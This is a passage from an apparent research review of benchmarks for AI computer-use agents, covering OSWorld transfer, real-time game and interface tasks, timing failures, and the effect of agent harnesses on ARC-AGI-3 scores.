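| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 72.4% | 53.9% |
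| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 39.0% | 24.2% |

The leading models' clicks usually moved the task forward, while dragging was less reliable. The judge rated about 90% of the Claude models' clicks as making progress, compared with about 40% of MiniMax M3's. These figures reflect planning as well as accuracy, because a click can hit its target and still make no progress, for example if the agent opens the wrong menu. The judge was also much worse than people at deciding whether a step made progress, but the gap between the models is probably too large to be explained by its errors. In the runs that people labelled, about 60% of all actions were clicks of some kind, so agents were not doing everything with scripts. But one typed command can replace dozens of clicks, so this percentage doesn't measure how much of the work was done by clicking.

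The audit by Dong and colleagues also suggests that aiming the mouse is no longer the main difficulty. Of the 122 failures that were the agent's own fault, only nine came from choosing the wrong coordinates or control. The most common fault, in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. Agents that do this can operate the interface but don't respond to what it shows. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen stayed unchanged.

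MiniMax M3 is the clearest case of a high OSWorld score that did not predict good results elsewhere. It scored 75.2% on OSWorld without a separate code tool, which is above the human baseline, but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. Wang and colleagues found that it often missed basic targets, such as the button that closes a window. Part of the problem could be a mismatch between the model and the test's screen coordinates, which would make it miss targets it had correctly identified. But its score also varied with the software, from 40.2% on tasks chosen to cover less commonly tested programs to 10.1% on tasks with unfamiliar versions of Linux or desktop layouts. Claude Opus 5 scored 81.2% and 74.7% on the same two groups. Shortcuts alone can't explain M3's OSWorld score, since it must have passed at least 109 of the 199 GUI tasks in that benchmark.

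## Does the skill carry over to other software?

Most OSWorld tasks use one or more of eight programs, which developers have been able to study since 2024. An agent could do well because it has learned how software works in general, or only because it has learned those eight programs. MiniMax M3's low score on OSWorld-Pro suggests that some agents have learned little beyond those programs. To find out how common this is, researchers have to test many agents on the same new software.

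### A test with 33 programs

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, including browsers, office tools, creative software and file managers. AI agents built most of the benchmark. For each program, an agent first wrote a checking module, a set of commands that read the program's internal state from sources such as a settings database or a saved file. The agent tried the module on the live program and fixed the commands that failed. A strong model then attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks, and the module and a language model graded each result separately. If they disagreed and the module was at fault, the system repaired the module.

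The system then generated the actual tasks. It started from goals a user might have, regardless of which checks existed, so that the tasks wouldn't be limited to what was easy to grade. It discarded short or trivial goals and wrote any missing checks. The average task has 6.9 checks, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. In a sample of 120 runs, the finished graders agreed with human reviewers 113 times, while a language model acting as judge agreed 95 times.

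The OSWorld scores below come from public reports, so the harness and step budget may have differed between the two tests. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | OSWorld | OpenComputer | Share of OSWorld score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 80% |
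| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 57% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 19% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 11% |

The models rank in nearly the same order on both tests, but the gaps between their scores are very different. GUI-OWL, a small model specialised in computer use, was about 20 points behind Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld and almost 59 points behind on OpenComputer.

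### Why scores fall between benchmarks

A drop like GUI-OWL's has at least three possible causes. The model's developers may have trained it specifically for OSWorld, for instance on similar tasks in the same programs. The new tasks may be harder. Or the model may lack general abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that short tasks seldom require.

OpenComputer's tasks are probably harder, since Wei and colleagues favoured the upper half of their difficulty scale, but a uniform increase in difficulty can't produce this pattern. In the formula that Stanford's AIMS Lab fitted to OSWorld 2.0, such an increase divides every agent's odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5.4's odds fell from 3 to 1 on OSWorld to about 2.2 to 1 on OpenComputer. The same reduction would have lowered GUI-OWL's success rate from 52.3% to about 44%, and even Kimi's larger reduction would have lowered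 it only to about 37%.

Harder tasks can still hurt weak agents more than strong ones. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more complex tasks in GIMP and LibreOffice, which OSWorld also uses. CoACT-1, which had scored 60.8% on OSWorld, completed none of the GIMP tasks and 8% of the LibreOffice ones. It did about as badly in two less familiar programs, completing 5% of the tasks in Tableau, a data-charting program, and 6% in a text editor that the researchers had given an unusual layout. Harder tasks in familiar programs were therefore enough to bring its score close to zero. CoACT-1 had only 30 steps per task, compared with 150 on OSWorld, but most of the tasks take an expert fewer than ten.

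Qwen-3.5-9B's score also fell less on new software than on harder tasks. According to *HybridCUA* (2026), it scored 32.0% on WindowsAgentArena, a 2024 suite that extends OSWorld's approach to Windows. It lost about ten points when the operating system and many of the programs changed, compared with 34 points on the harder tasks in OpenComputer. Developers could have trained for WindowsAgentArena too, so the drop on unfamiliar software may be larger than ten points.

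General ability explains why some models' scores fall so much more than others' on the harder tasks. Qwen-3.5-27B and Qwen-3.5-9B belong to the same family and presumably had similar training, yet the larger model kept 57% of its OSWorld score and the smaller one kept 19%. Qwen-3.5-9B is a general model, yet it lost about as much of its score as the specialised EvoCUA-8B.

The evidence on whether training aimed at the benchmark carries over is more mixed. GUI-OWL beat Qwen-3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld but lost to it by two on OpenComputer, as one would expect if GUI-OWL's training had been too narrow. But EvoCUA-8B beat the same Qwen model on both benchmarks. *SoftwareGym* (2026) compared the effects of different training data, using tasks in 12 kinds of software. Training on OSWorld gave an average score of 20.8% over three runs, while training on a wide range of artificial programs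 gave 26.7%. The scores from individual runs overlapped slightly, and the artificial programs may have resembled the test tasks more closely than OSWorld did. Training on both gave 35.0% in the first run, which suggests that practice on OSWorld helps with other software but is too narrow by itself.

Weaker general ability, which harder tasks expose, is thus the likeliest main cause of the small models' losses. Narrow training probably made GUI-OWL's worse.

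### Scientific programs

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests agents on programs that few office workers use. Its 146 tasks include drawing molecules in ChemDraw, outlining tissue in microscope images with QuPath, and simulating fluids in OpenFOAM. Researchers with PhD-level knowledge proposed some of the tasks, and the team developed others with an AI assistant from material such as software tutorials. The agent gets no lessons in the software and has to work out how to use it from what it already knows, the instruction, the current screen, and its last five screenshots and replies. Most tasks allow 100 steps, and graders examine the resulting files and give partial credit.

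| Model | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $6.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.9% | $6.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.4% | $7.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.1% | $2.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31.8% | $2.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.2% | $11.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% | $3.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.6% | $0.23 |

The study also tested four other models, including MiniMax M3. Across all 12 models, 26.3% of runs earned full credit. Of the 1,100 failures that the test set-up hadn't caused, 667 ended without the required file or result, nearly always because the agent had run out of steps. The four strongest models failed this way in 1% to 25% of runs, compared with 60% to 78% for M3 and four other models.

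These scores reflect scientific knowledge as well as skill with software. In statistics, the models with published results scored between about 66% and 97%. In chemistry, the best model, Fable 5.1, reached only 44%, and Astra scored about 6%. In one chemistry task, Opus 5 had to reconstruct a complicated molecule from a drawing. It got the atoms and bonds right but misread the three-dimensional direction of some bonds, and it checked its answer only against its own reconstruction. More skill with the software wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Agents could also use typed commands in 122 of the tasks. There is no human baseline, so the results can't show how a scientist new to the software would compare.

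The study varied the language of the instructions on the 23 QuPath tasks. Opus 5 scored 53.1% in Japanese, 45.3% in Thai, 44.1% in English, 43.0% in Spanish, 33.9% in French and 29.7% in Chinese. Sonnet 5 ranged from 7.7% in Thai to 18.0% in Japanese. Each score comes from a single run, in which one task is worth 4.3 points. None of the differences from English was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the variation in Opus's scores comes from two long tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed to finish.

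An older study, *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025), found a clearer effect. It tested six agents on 202 tasks in 30 Mac applications. The commercial computer-use agents completed more than 30% of the tasks and the small research models less than 5%. Scores in Arabic were on average 28.8% lower than in English. The whole interface was in Arabic, though, so the right-to-left layout may have caused part of the drop.

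### Editing pictures and video

Two other 2026 benchmarks separate operating a program from judging what it produces. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GoldiBench*, used five programs for photo editing, drawing and 3D design, including GIMP, Inkscape and Blender. They made each target picture by applying hidden settings to a starting picture, then posed the task in three ways. The agent got the tools and exact values, or the target and the names of the tools, or only the target. They scored the result as

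closeness = 1 − ΔE(result, target) / ΔE(start, target),

where ΔE measures how different two pictures' colours look. Doing nothing gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1. To pass, an edit needed a closeness of at least 0.75 and a remaining difference of no more than 4.

These are the pass rates when agents worked through the interface:

| Model | Tools and values given | Target and tools given | Only target given |
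|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.5% | 32.7% | 17.8% |
| Holo4-27B | 52.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 17.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 16.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The first column shows that the models differ sharply in how well their ability to operate software carries over. Opus 5.5 almost always entered known settings correctly. OpenCUA-72B, a specialised model, scored 43% on OSWorld in the same researchers' harness but only 16.2% here. Its lack of visual judgement can't explain the drop, because it was given every value.

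The other columns show that the best models can pick the right control but not the right amount to move it, much as the leading models in the Artificial Analysis study could operate Office but not follow a drawn line. They also rarely check their results. In a version where models wrote their settings as a list and could view up to four results, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost always stopped after the first. When the researchers made them use all four, Opus's pass rate rose from 13% to 30% and GPT-6.1 Sol's from 19% to 50%.

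OSWorld's GIMP tasks had already shown signs of this problem. Yang and colleagues sorted them and found that 94 agents had succeeded on 85% of the tasks about operating the interface but only 39% of the edits whose instructions named no tool. GoldiBench's human participants judged finished edits rather than making their own, so we don't know how many people could match a target this closely by eye.

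In video editing, agents are much better at preparing a project than at doing the edit. *CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 186 tasks in seven programs, including Premiere Pro, Photoshop and After Effects. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 89% on set-up and file management but 45% on the editing itself. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small specialised model, scored 75% on set-up and file management and 22% on editing. Its higher score again suggests that a small model can navigate an unfamiliar program if the task is simple enough. In one failure, an agent that had zoomed in on the timeline assumed the clips outside its view were missing and added them again.

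The CutVerse figures call for some caution because AI models graded the runs and the paper's abstract gives a success rate of 36.0%, while the overall averages in its tables range from 44% to 68%.

### Everyday apps, with people for comparison

*OS-Omni* built 18 applications for its test, including a photo editor and imitations of services for shopping, banking, ordering food, hailing a ride and planning a route. These applications had no manuals or tutorials for an agent to learn from, and 180 of the 300 tasks use at least one of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 201 tasks overall, so it must have completed at least 81 of those 180, even if it completed all 120 of the others. Because the applications resemble well-known services, this is evidence that the skill carries over to new programs of a familiar kind.

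| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 68.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 45.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 6.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 8.3% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% | 10.4% |

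People did about equally well on every platform, and the Mac tasks took them less time than the Linux ones, so harder tasks can't easily explain why the agents did so much worse on Apple's systems. Each platform has only 48 tasks, but a fall of 30 points or more is too large to be chance. Agents may have had less practice on Apple's systems, or the software that carries out their clicks may work less well there.

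The two smallest models, Qwen 3.8 27B and 9B, completed none of the Linux tasks. OSWorld also uses Linux, so unfamiliar platforms can't be their main problem. The tasks may have been too long for these models, since people needed an average of about 68 actions to complete each one.

### Which desktop scores carry over

For the leading general models, a high OSWorld score is a fairly good guide to performance in other office and everyday programs on Linux. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 scored about nine-tenths as high on OpenComputer as on OSWorld, and the newest models beat people on OS-Omni's Linux tasks. An OSWorld score is a much poorer guide to performance on a Mac or an iPhone, in chemistry software, or on tasks that require judging a picture by eye. It also doesn't predict success in games, as Sonnet 4.6's results on GameWorld showed.

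A small model's benchmark score, whether the model is general or specialised, is a poor guide to how well it handles anything beyond short, simple tasks. Even a large model with a high score may do badly on other software. GLM-5.3 did nearly as well as people on OS-Omni's Linux tasks but completed only about one in 16 of the Windows tasks.

A model's OSWorld score alone doesn't show whether its skill carries over to other software. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 both scored about 75% on OSWorld. GPT-5.4 kept most of its score on OpenComputer, but M3 delivered no result in at least 60% of its runs on scientific software.

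## Do agents fail in changing software because they are slow or because they choose badly?

Most of the programs in the last section stay the same until the agent acts. In software that keeps changing, an agent can choose the right action for the screen it saw but act after the screen has changed. A faster model would make fewer of these mistakes, but speed doesn't help an agent that would choose wrongly even with unlimited time. Researchers can separate the two problems by comparing live runs of a task with runs in which the software pauses while the agent chooses.

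### Four moments in one action

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) divides a single action into four moments: the environment changes, the agent receives a screenshot showing the change, the agent commits to a decision that nothing can then alter, and the application receives the click or keystroke.

Their main example is a balloon that drifts across a window while the agent tries to click it. In one run, the model located the balloon correctly in its screenshot, but the balloon kept moving while the model worked, and the click missed by 84 pixels. Chen and Wang distinguish four ways in which such a click can fail:

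| Failure | What happens with the balloon | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The balloon appears and vanishes between two screenshots | Watching the screen continuously |
| Stale | A newer screenshot arrives before the agent commits, but the agent aims at the old position | Letting new screenshots change an unfinished decision |
| Invalidated | The aim is right when the agent commits, but the balloon moves before the click arrives | Delivering the click sooner |
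| Late | The click arrives after the time limit | Responding faster |

An agent's total response time doesn't show why it failed. In two runs of another task, the agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the agent's latest screenshot, and both failed. In the first run, the notification disappeared after the agent had committed to the click, so delivering the click faster might have helped. In the second, the notification disappeared after the screenshot but before the agent committed to the click, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

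### The balloon experiments

Chen and Wang built five small tasks based on events in ordinary interfaces. Besides the balloon and the notification, the tasks involve a login code that expires, a banner that pushes a button down the page, and a trading signal that switches between "buy" and "sell". They ran the tasks paused, live and in replay. In replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots at the same times as in a live run, but an action that was right for the first screen still counts. If an agent does well in replay but badly live, it failed because its action was no longer valid when it arrived, not because the changing screen confused it.

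One agent, which used separate models for planning and for locating targets, fell from 96% in replay to 29% live. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, clicked the notification in every paused and replayed trial but in none of the live ones, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted only four. But it also fell from 100% to 0% on the balloon and the trading signal, even though its actions arrived within the time limit.

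To find out why, Chen and Wang kept the response time the same and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates of the click. When the balloon moved at 4 to 16 pixels per second, the success rate rose from 0% for clicks aimed at its first position to 100% for clicks aimed at its latest position before the agent committed to the click.

They also tried starting the model again from a newer screenshot. These are Qwen3.8-27B's successes in 100 trials:

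| Change on the screen | Keep the first decision | Start the model again | Update the pending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Starting again with a second model call works if the screen changes once and then stays still. With a drifting balloon, it can turn a hit into a miss, because the second call adds as much as 6.1 seconds, during which the balloon keeps moving. Updating the coordinates instead takes about a millisecond.

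The update relies on code written for each task, though, and it raised the success rate of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, only from 0% to 69%. It also can't help with the trading task, because when the signal switches from "buy" to "sell", the agent needs a different action and has to decide again.

These experiments show that timing alone can make a correct decision fail. They don't show how often this happens in real software, partly because Chen and Wang gave an agent a timing test only after it had passed the paused version, which removed most bad choices. They also tested only small open models.

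### What a waiting screen hides

A benchmark can't detect any of the four failures if its screens don't change until the agent acts. OSWorld's virtual machine keeps running while the agent decides, but Chen and Wang note that acting late doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds there.

In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much timing matters on OSWorld and found little effect. They ran Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 of the benchmark's tasks, and in 17.4% of steps the screen changed noticeably between the agent's screenshot and its action. Adding a program that monitors the screen while the model thinks cut this share to 8.3%, but success rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, well within the variation between runs.

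Most of the changes were evidently harmless, since the area around the agent's target changed before only 1.2% of its clicks and other targeted actions, even without the watcher. An OSWorld score therefore shows how well an agent chooses when it has time, but almost nothing about whether it would be fast enough in software that keeps changing while it decides. This doesn't make the score wrong for office work, where agents usually have time too.

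### Stopping the clock for stronger models

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models under both paused and live conditions. Of its 50 tasks, 30 are on imitation websites, such as winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and 20 are in games, such as steering a snake to five apples. The agent gets one screenshot per second, with labels for the items it can click, which makes aiming easier.

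With high reasoning effort and the software paused while they reasoned, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks. When the software kept running, Opus completed 14% and Gemini 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 58% with the software paused and 8% with it running.

A live score also depends on how busy the company's servers are. Tang and colleagues therefore added a "token clock", which moves the task forward by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates. If a model generates *n* tokens before it acts, the delay is

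Δ*t* = *n* / 64 seconds,

however fast the servers run. Under this clock, Opus completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 34%. Both did better than in the live test but far worse than in the paused one, so slow servers account for only part of the loss. The models also spend too many words on decisions that can't wait. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with ten seconds per move, Gemini kept rechecking coordinates for 1,501 tokens and ran out of time.

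The scores depend on the choice of 64 tokens per second. At low effort, Opus completed 30% of the tasks at 32 tokens per second, 44% at 64, and 62% when generating tokens took no time.

When the task was paused, high reasoning effort beat low effort for all six models compared. Under the token clock, high effort lowered Opus's score from 44% to 30% but raised the score of Kimi K3, an open model, from 24% to 36%. A developer who tunes a model on paused tasks could therefore choose a setting that makes it perform worse on live ones.

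### When a weaker but faster player wins

If speed were the only problem, small, fast models should do well in software that doesn't wait for them. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a shooting game. In its single-player level, the player has five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire. The turn-based version waits for the model's action before each short step, while the live versions advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds without waiting. Scores run from 0 to 1.

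| Player | Typical response time | Turn-based | Live, 250 ms steps | Live, 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.1 s | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bot with hand-written rules | almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited. In the slower live version, it lost to Qwen 3.5 27B, which made worse choices but responded about 15 times as fast. Gemini also lost to a simple bot in both live versions. But Qwen 3.5 9B was even faster and scored almost nothing, so quick responses help only if the decisions are reasonably good.

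The live versions further disadvantage slow models because each action lasts for one step, and the character then stands still until the next action arrives. At its typical speed, Gemini acted about once every 13 steps in the slower version and once every 80 in the faster one. A person would keep running while thinking. Some of Gemini's loss therefore comes from the stopping rule rather than from outdated decisions. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking mode, so these scores probably understate how well the models can play when the game waits.

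### League of Legends

*LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tests agents in League of Legends, a commercial game in which each player controls a single character, called a champion. It has 36 tasks, one per champion, with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes. In one, the agent has to reach level 6, learn the champion's strongest ability and raise its maximum health by 350 points. In another, it has to kill a monster and then destroy an enemy tower. Ten tasks include computer-controlled champions set to beginner difficulty, and the other 26 have no opposing champions. The agent sees the game through screenshots and plays with the mouse and keyboard, and the game never pauses.

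| Model | Reasoning effort | Tasks completed | Seconds per response | Responses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 9 (25.0%) | 7.5 | 44 |
| | Medium | 9 (25.0%) | 8.4 | 38 |
| | High | 6 (16.7%) | 16.7 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 5 (13.9%) | 8.9 | 43 |
| | Medium | 4 (11.1%) | 11.4 | 33 |
| | High | 4 (11.1%) | 10.3 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Low | 2 (5.6%) | 2.8 | 90 |
| | Medium | 1 (2.8%) | 3.1 | 92 |
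| | High | 0 (0%) | 4.7 | 77 |

Two players who had each played more than 200 matches completed all 36 tasks. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how a beginner would do.

No model did better at high effort than at low effort. For Astra, high effort more than doubled the response time and left it with fewer chances to act. But the sample is so small that nine successes in 36 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 41%, and the fall from nine successes to six could be chance. Yu also cautions that the comparison does not isolate the effect of delay, because Sol responded more slowly at medium effort than at high effort and there was no paused version.

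One run shows how much a long delay can matter. Astra, playing the champion Warwick, took a screenshot during a fight and needed 144.6 seconds to respond. By then Warwick had killed a monster and died. The next screenshot showed an inactivity warning where Astra had clicked.

DeepSeek was the fastest of the three but completed the fewest tasks. In one recorded game, it repeatedly clicked in the wrong place and spent many of its turns in the shop window. In another, it right-clicked 101 times and was still at level 1 near its own base.

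The test's cap of 100 responses puts fast models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek reached it in 55 of its 72 runs at low and medium effort, typically with more than a third of the time left. In 11 of those runs, the task required it to keep playing until the deadline, so stopping early ruled out success. But in 32 of the 55 runs, DeepSeek had met none of the task's requirements by then, and more clicks of the same kind probably would not have led to success in many of them.

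The tasks that agents completed also suggest that timing and skill both matter. Of the 40 successful runs across all models, 38 were on tasks that involved collecting resources or developing the champion. Agents never met a requirement to kill an enemy champion (0 of 45 checks) or to help an ally do so (0 of 27), even against beginner-level opponents. Fighting requires aim and judgement as well as quick reactions. In 60 of the 324 runs, the agent gave up by declaring that it could not proceed. Some of these runs may already have been lost, for example because the champion had died too often, but giving up was a bad choice in any run that the agent could still have completed.

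### Messages that vanish between screenshots

Everyday software changes too, though usually less often than a game. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, which has 149 tasks in the kinds of desktop programs that OSWorld uses. In these tasks, something important happens between the agent's screenshots. A dialog may interrupt the work, a list may change its order, or a video may briefly show information the agent needs.

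In one task, a login page briefly tells the user to click Refresh. The message disappears before the next screenshot, and ordinary agents keep clicking Login. The mid-task messages in OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, stay in an inbox or chat channel, where an agent can find them later.

The best existing agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.8% on OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 8.1%, compared with 27.2%. Some of the drop may come from harder tasks, and there are no human scores. The models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading agents.

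Liu and colleagues then recorded the screen and used a program to pick the most informative frames for Qwen. This raised the score only from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. Most of the rise to their final score of 22.1% came after they added a second model, GPT-5.4 mini, to review progress and advise on the next step. When Qwen did the reviewing itself, the full system scored 11.3%, less than Qwen alone. The missing moments were thus of limited use to Qwen, which often failed to respond to them correctly.

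### Watching the screen while thinking

NightWatch, the watcher that Su and colleagues tested on OSWorld, is a very small model that follows the screen at ten frames per second. It answers simple questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the target of a click is still in place. Using fixed rules based on these answers, NightWatch can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has changed, or start the next step as soon as the screen settles, all without changing the main model.

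In a game of whack-a-mole, for example, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole, but by the time it was about to click, almost five seconds later, the mole had moved. NightWatch cancelled the click and supplied a new screenshot, and the agent hit the mole in its new position. The agent won all three runs with NightWatch and none without it.

The average gain was much smaller. On 49 tasks with changing web pages, NightWatch raised MiMo-V2.6-Flash's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of two or three tasks, while results varied by four to five points from run to run. Qwen3.8-27B did not improve. MiMo solved 26 of the 49 tasks at least once in three runs both with and without NightWatch, so any benefit probably came from more consistent success on tasks it could already solve.

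NightWatch has to restart the main model when something changes, the same strategy that failed with the drifting balloon. On 21 of the web tasks, MiMo failed every time, with or without help. With NightWatch, 53 of its 63 runs on these tasks ran out of time. MiMo reasoned for an average of 9.1 seconds per step, and the notifications and games often changed faster than that, so these tasks call for a faster agent. On the 11 OSWorld tasks that it always failed, MiMo usually finished by itself and submitted a wrong result, so there it needs to make better choices rather than act faster.

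### Failures that remain when the software waits

Comparing the live and paused scores on Realtime-Bench gives a rough estimate of how many failures are due to slowness. Opus 5 failed 86% of the tasks live and 30% paused, so pausing removed about two-thirds of its failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 92% live and 42% paused, a reduction of a little over half. Tang and colleagues designed the tasks so that delays would lead to failure, so the share of failures due to slowness would be much lower in ordinary office work.

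An AI judge also assigned one main cause to each of 2,326 failed live runs. It attributed 19.0% to excessive thinking, 13.0% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment, and 9.0% to not noticing a change. Most of the others were unfinished attempts or errors in operating the interface. Timing plays a smaller role in these figures than in the paused scores, perhaps because delay can contribute to a failure without being its main cause.

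Some time-related failures were still bad choices. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to the right, decided to wait for a second, and crashed. Three fast models that don't adjust their effort almost never failed by thinking too long, but they acted or waited at the wrong moment in 26.1% of their failures, twice the average.

Agents are not always slower than people. Tang and colleagues also tested 27 people on the live tasks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, Astra completed 52.2% and people only 7.3%, apparently because people needed longer to read detailed instructions and learn unfamiliar rules.

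Faster responses would therefore help agents most in games, but would not have been enough for the models of early 2026. In GameWorld, the best agent fell far short of the novice even though the game paused for every decision. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Opus 5 completed 70% of Realtime-Bench with the clock stopped. That figure can't be compared with the 72.0% people scored in the games, because it includes the web tasks, on which people did badly.

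## How much of the gap is the model and how much its harness?

A model receives only what its harness sends and can take only the actions the harness allows, so either may cause slow or poor play. The harness determines which earlier screenshots, actions and notes go into the next prompt. It may also add a route finder for a game map, adjust a click to follow a drifting balloon, or allow retries, as in Agent S3's ten attempts at each OSWorld task.

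A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together. To find out how much the harness contributes, researchers have to run the same model in two different harnesses. In 2026 they did this with puzzle games and OSWorld.

### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games that an in-house studio made for the test. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts at most seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on a cell. The player gets no rules or stated goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by playing. Nothing changes until the player acts, because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning, not reflexes.

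Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden, and uses 55 of them to test commercial models.

The scoring rewards efficient learning. For each level the agent completes,

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the median number among the people who completed the level. Private reasoning doesn't count as an action. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%. It can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by being quicker than people, but not on a whole game. Later levels also count more. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

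ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The first human baseline was the second-best player on each game, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. After ARC Prize switched to the median player, the four models tested at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The harsh scoring formula doesn't explain these results, because ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, so every completed level earns at least 4%. Opus 4.6, at 0.5%, can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by their importance.

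The human score of 100% means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. On the public games, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games.

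### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games in July 2026, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible reply. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost track of what it had already tried.

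OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. It kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides what to write down for its next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, with the costs rounded to the nearest $100:

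| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

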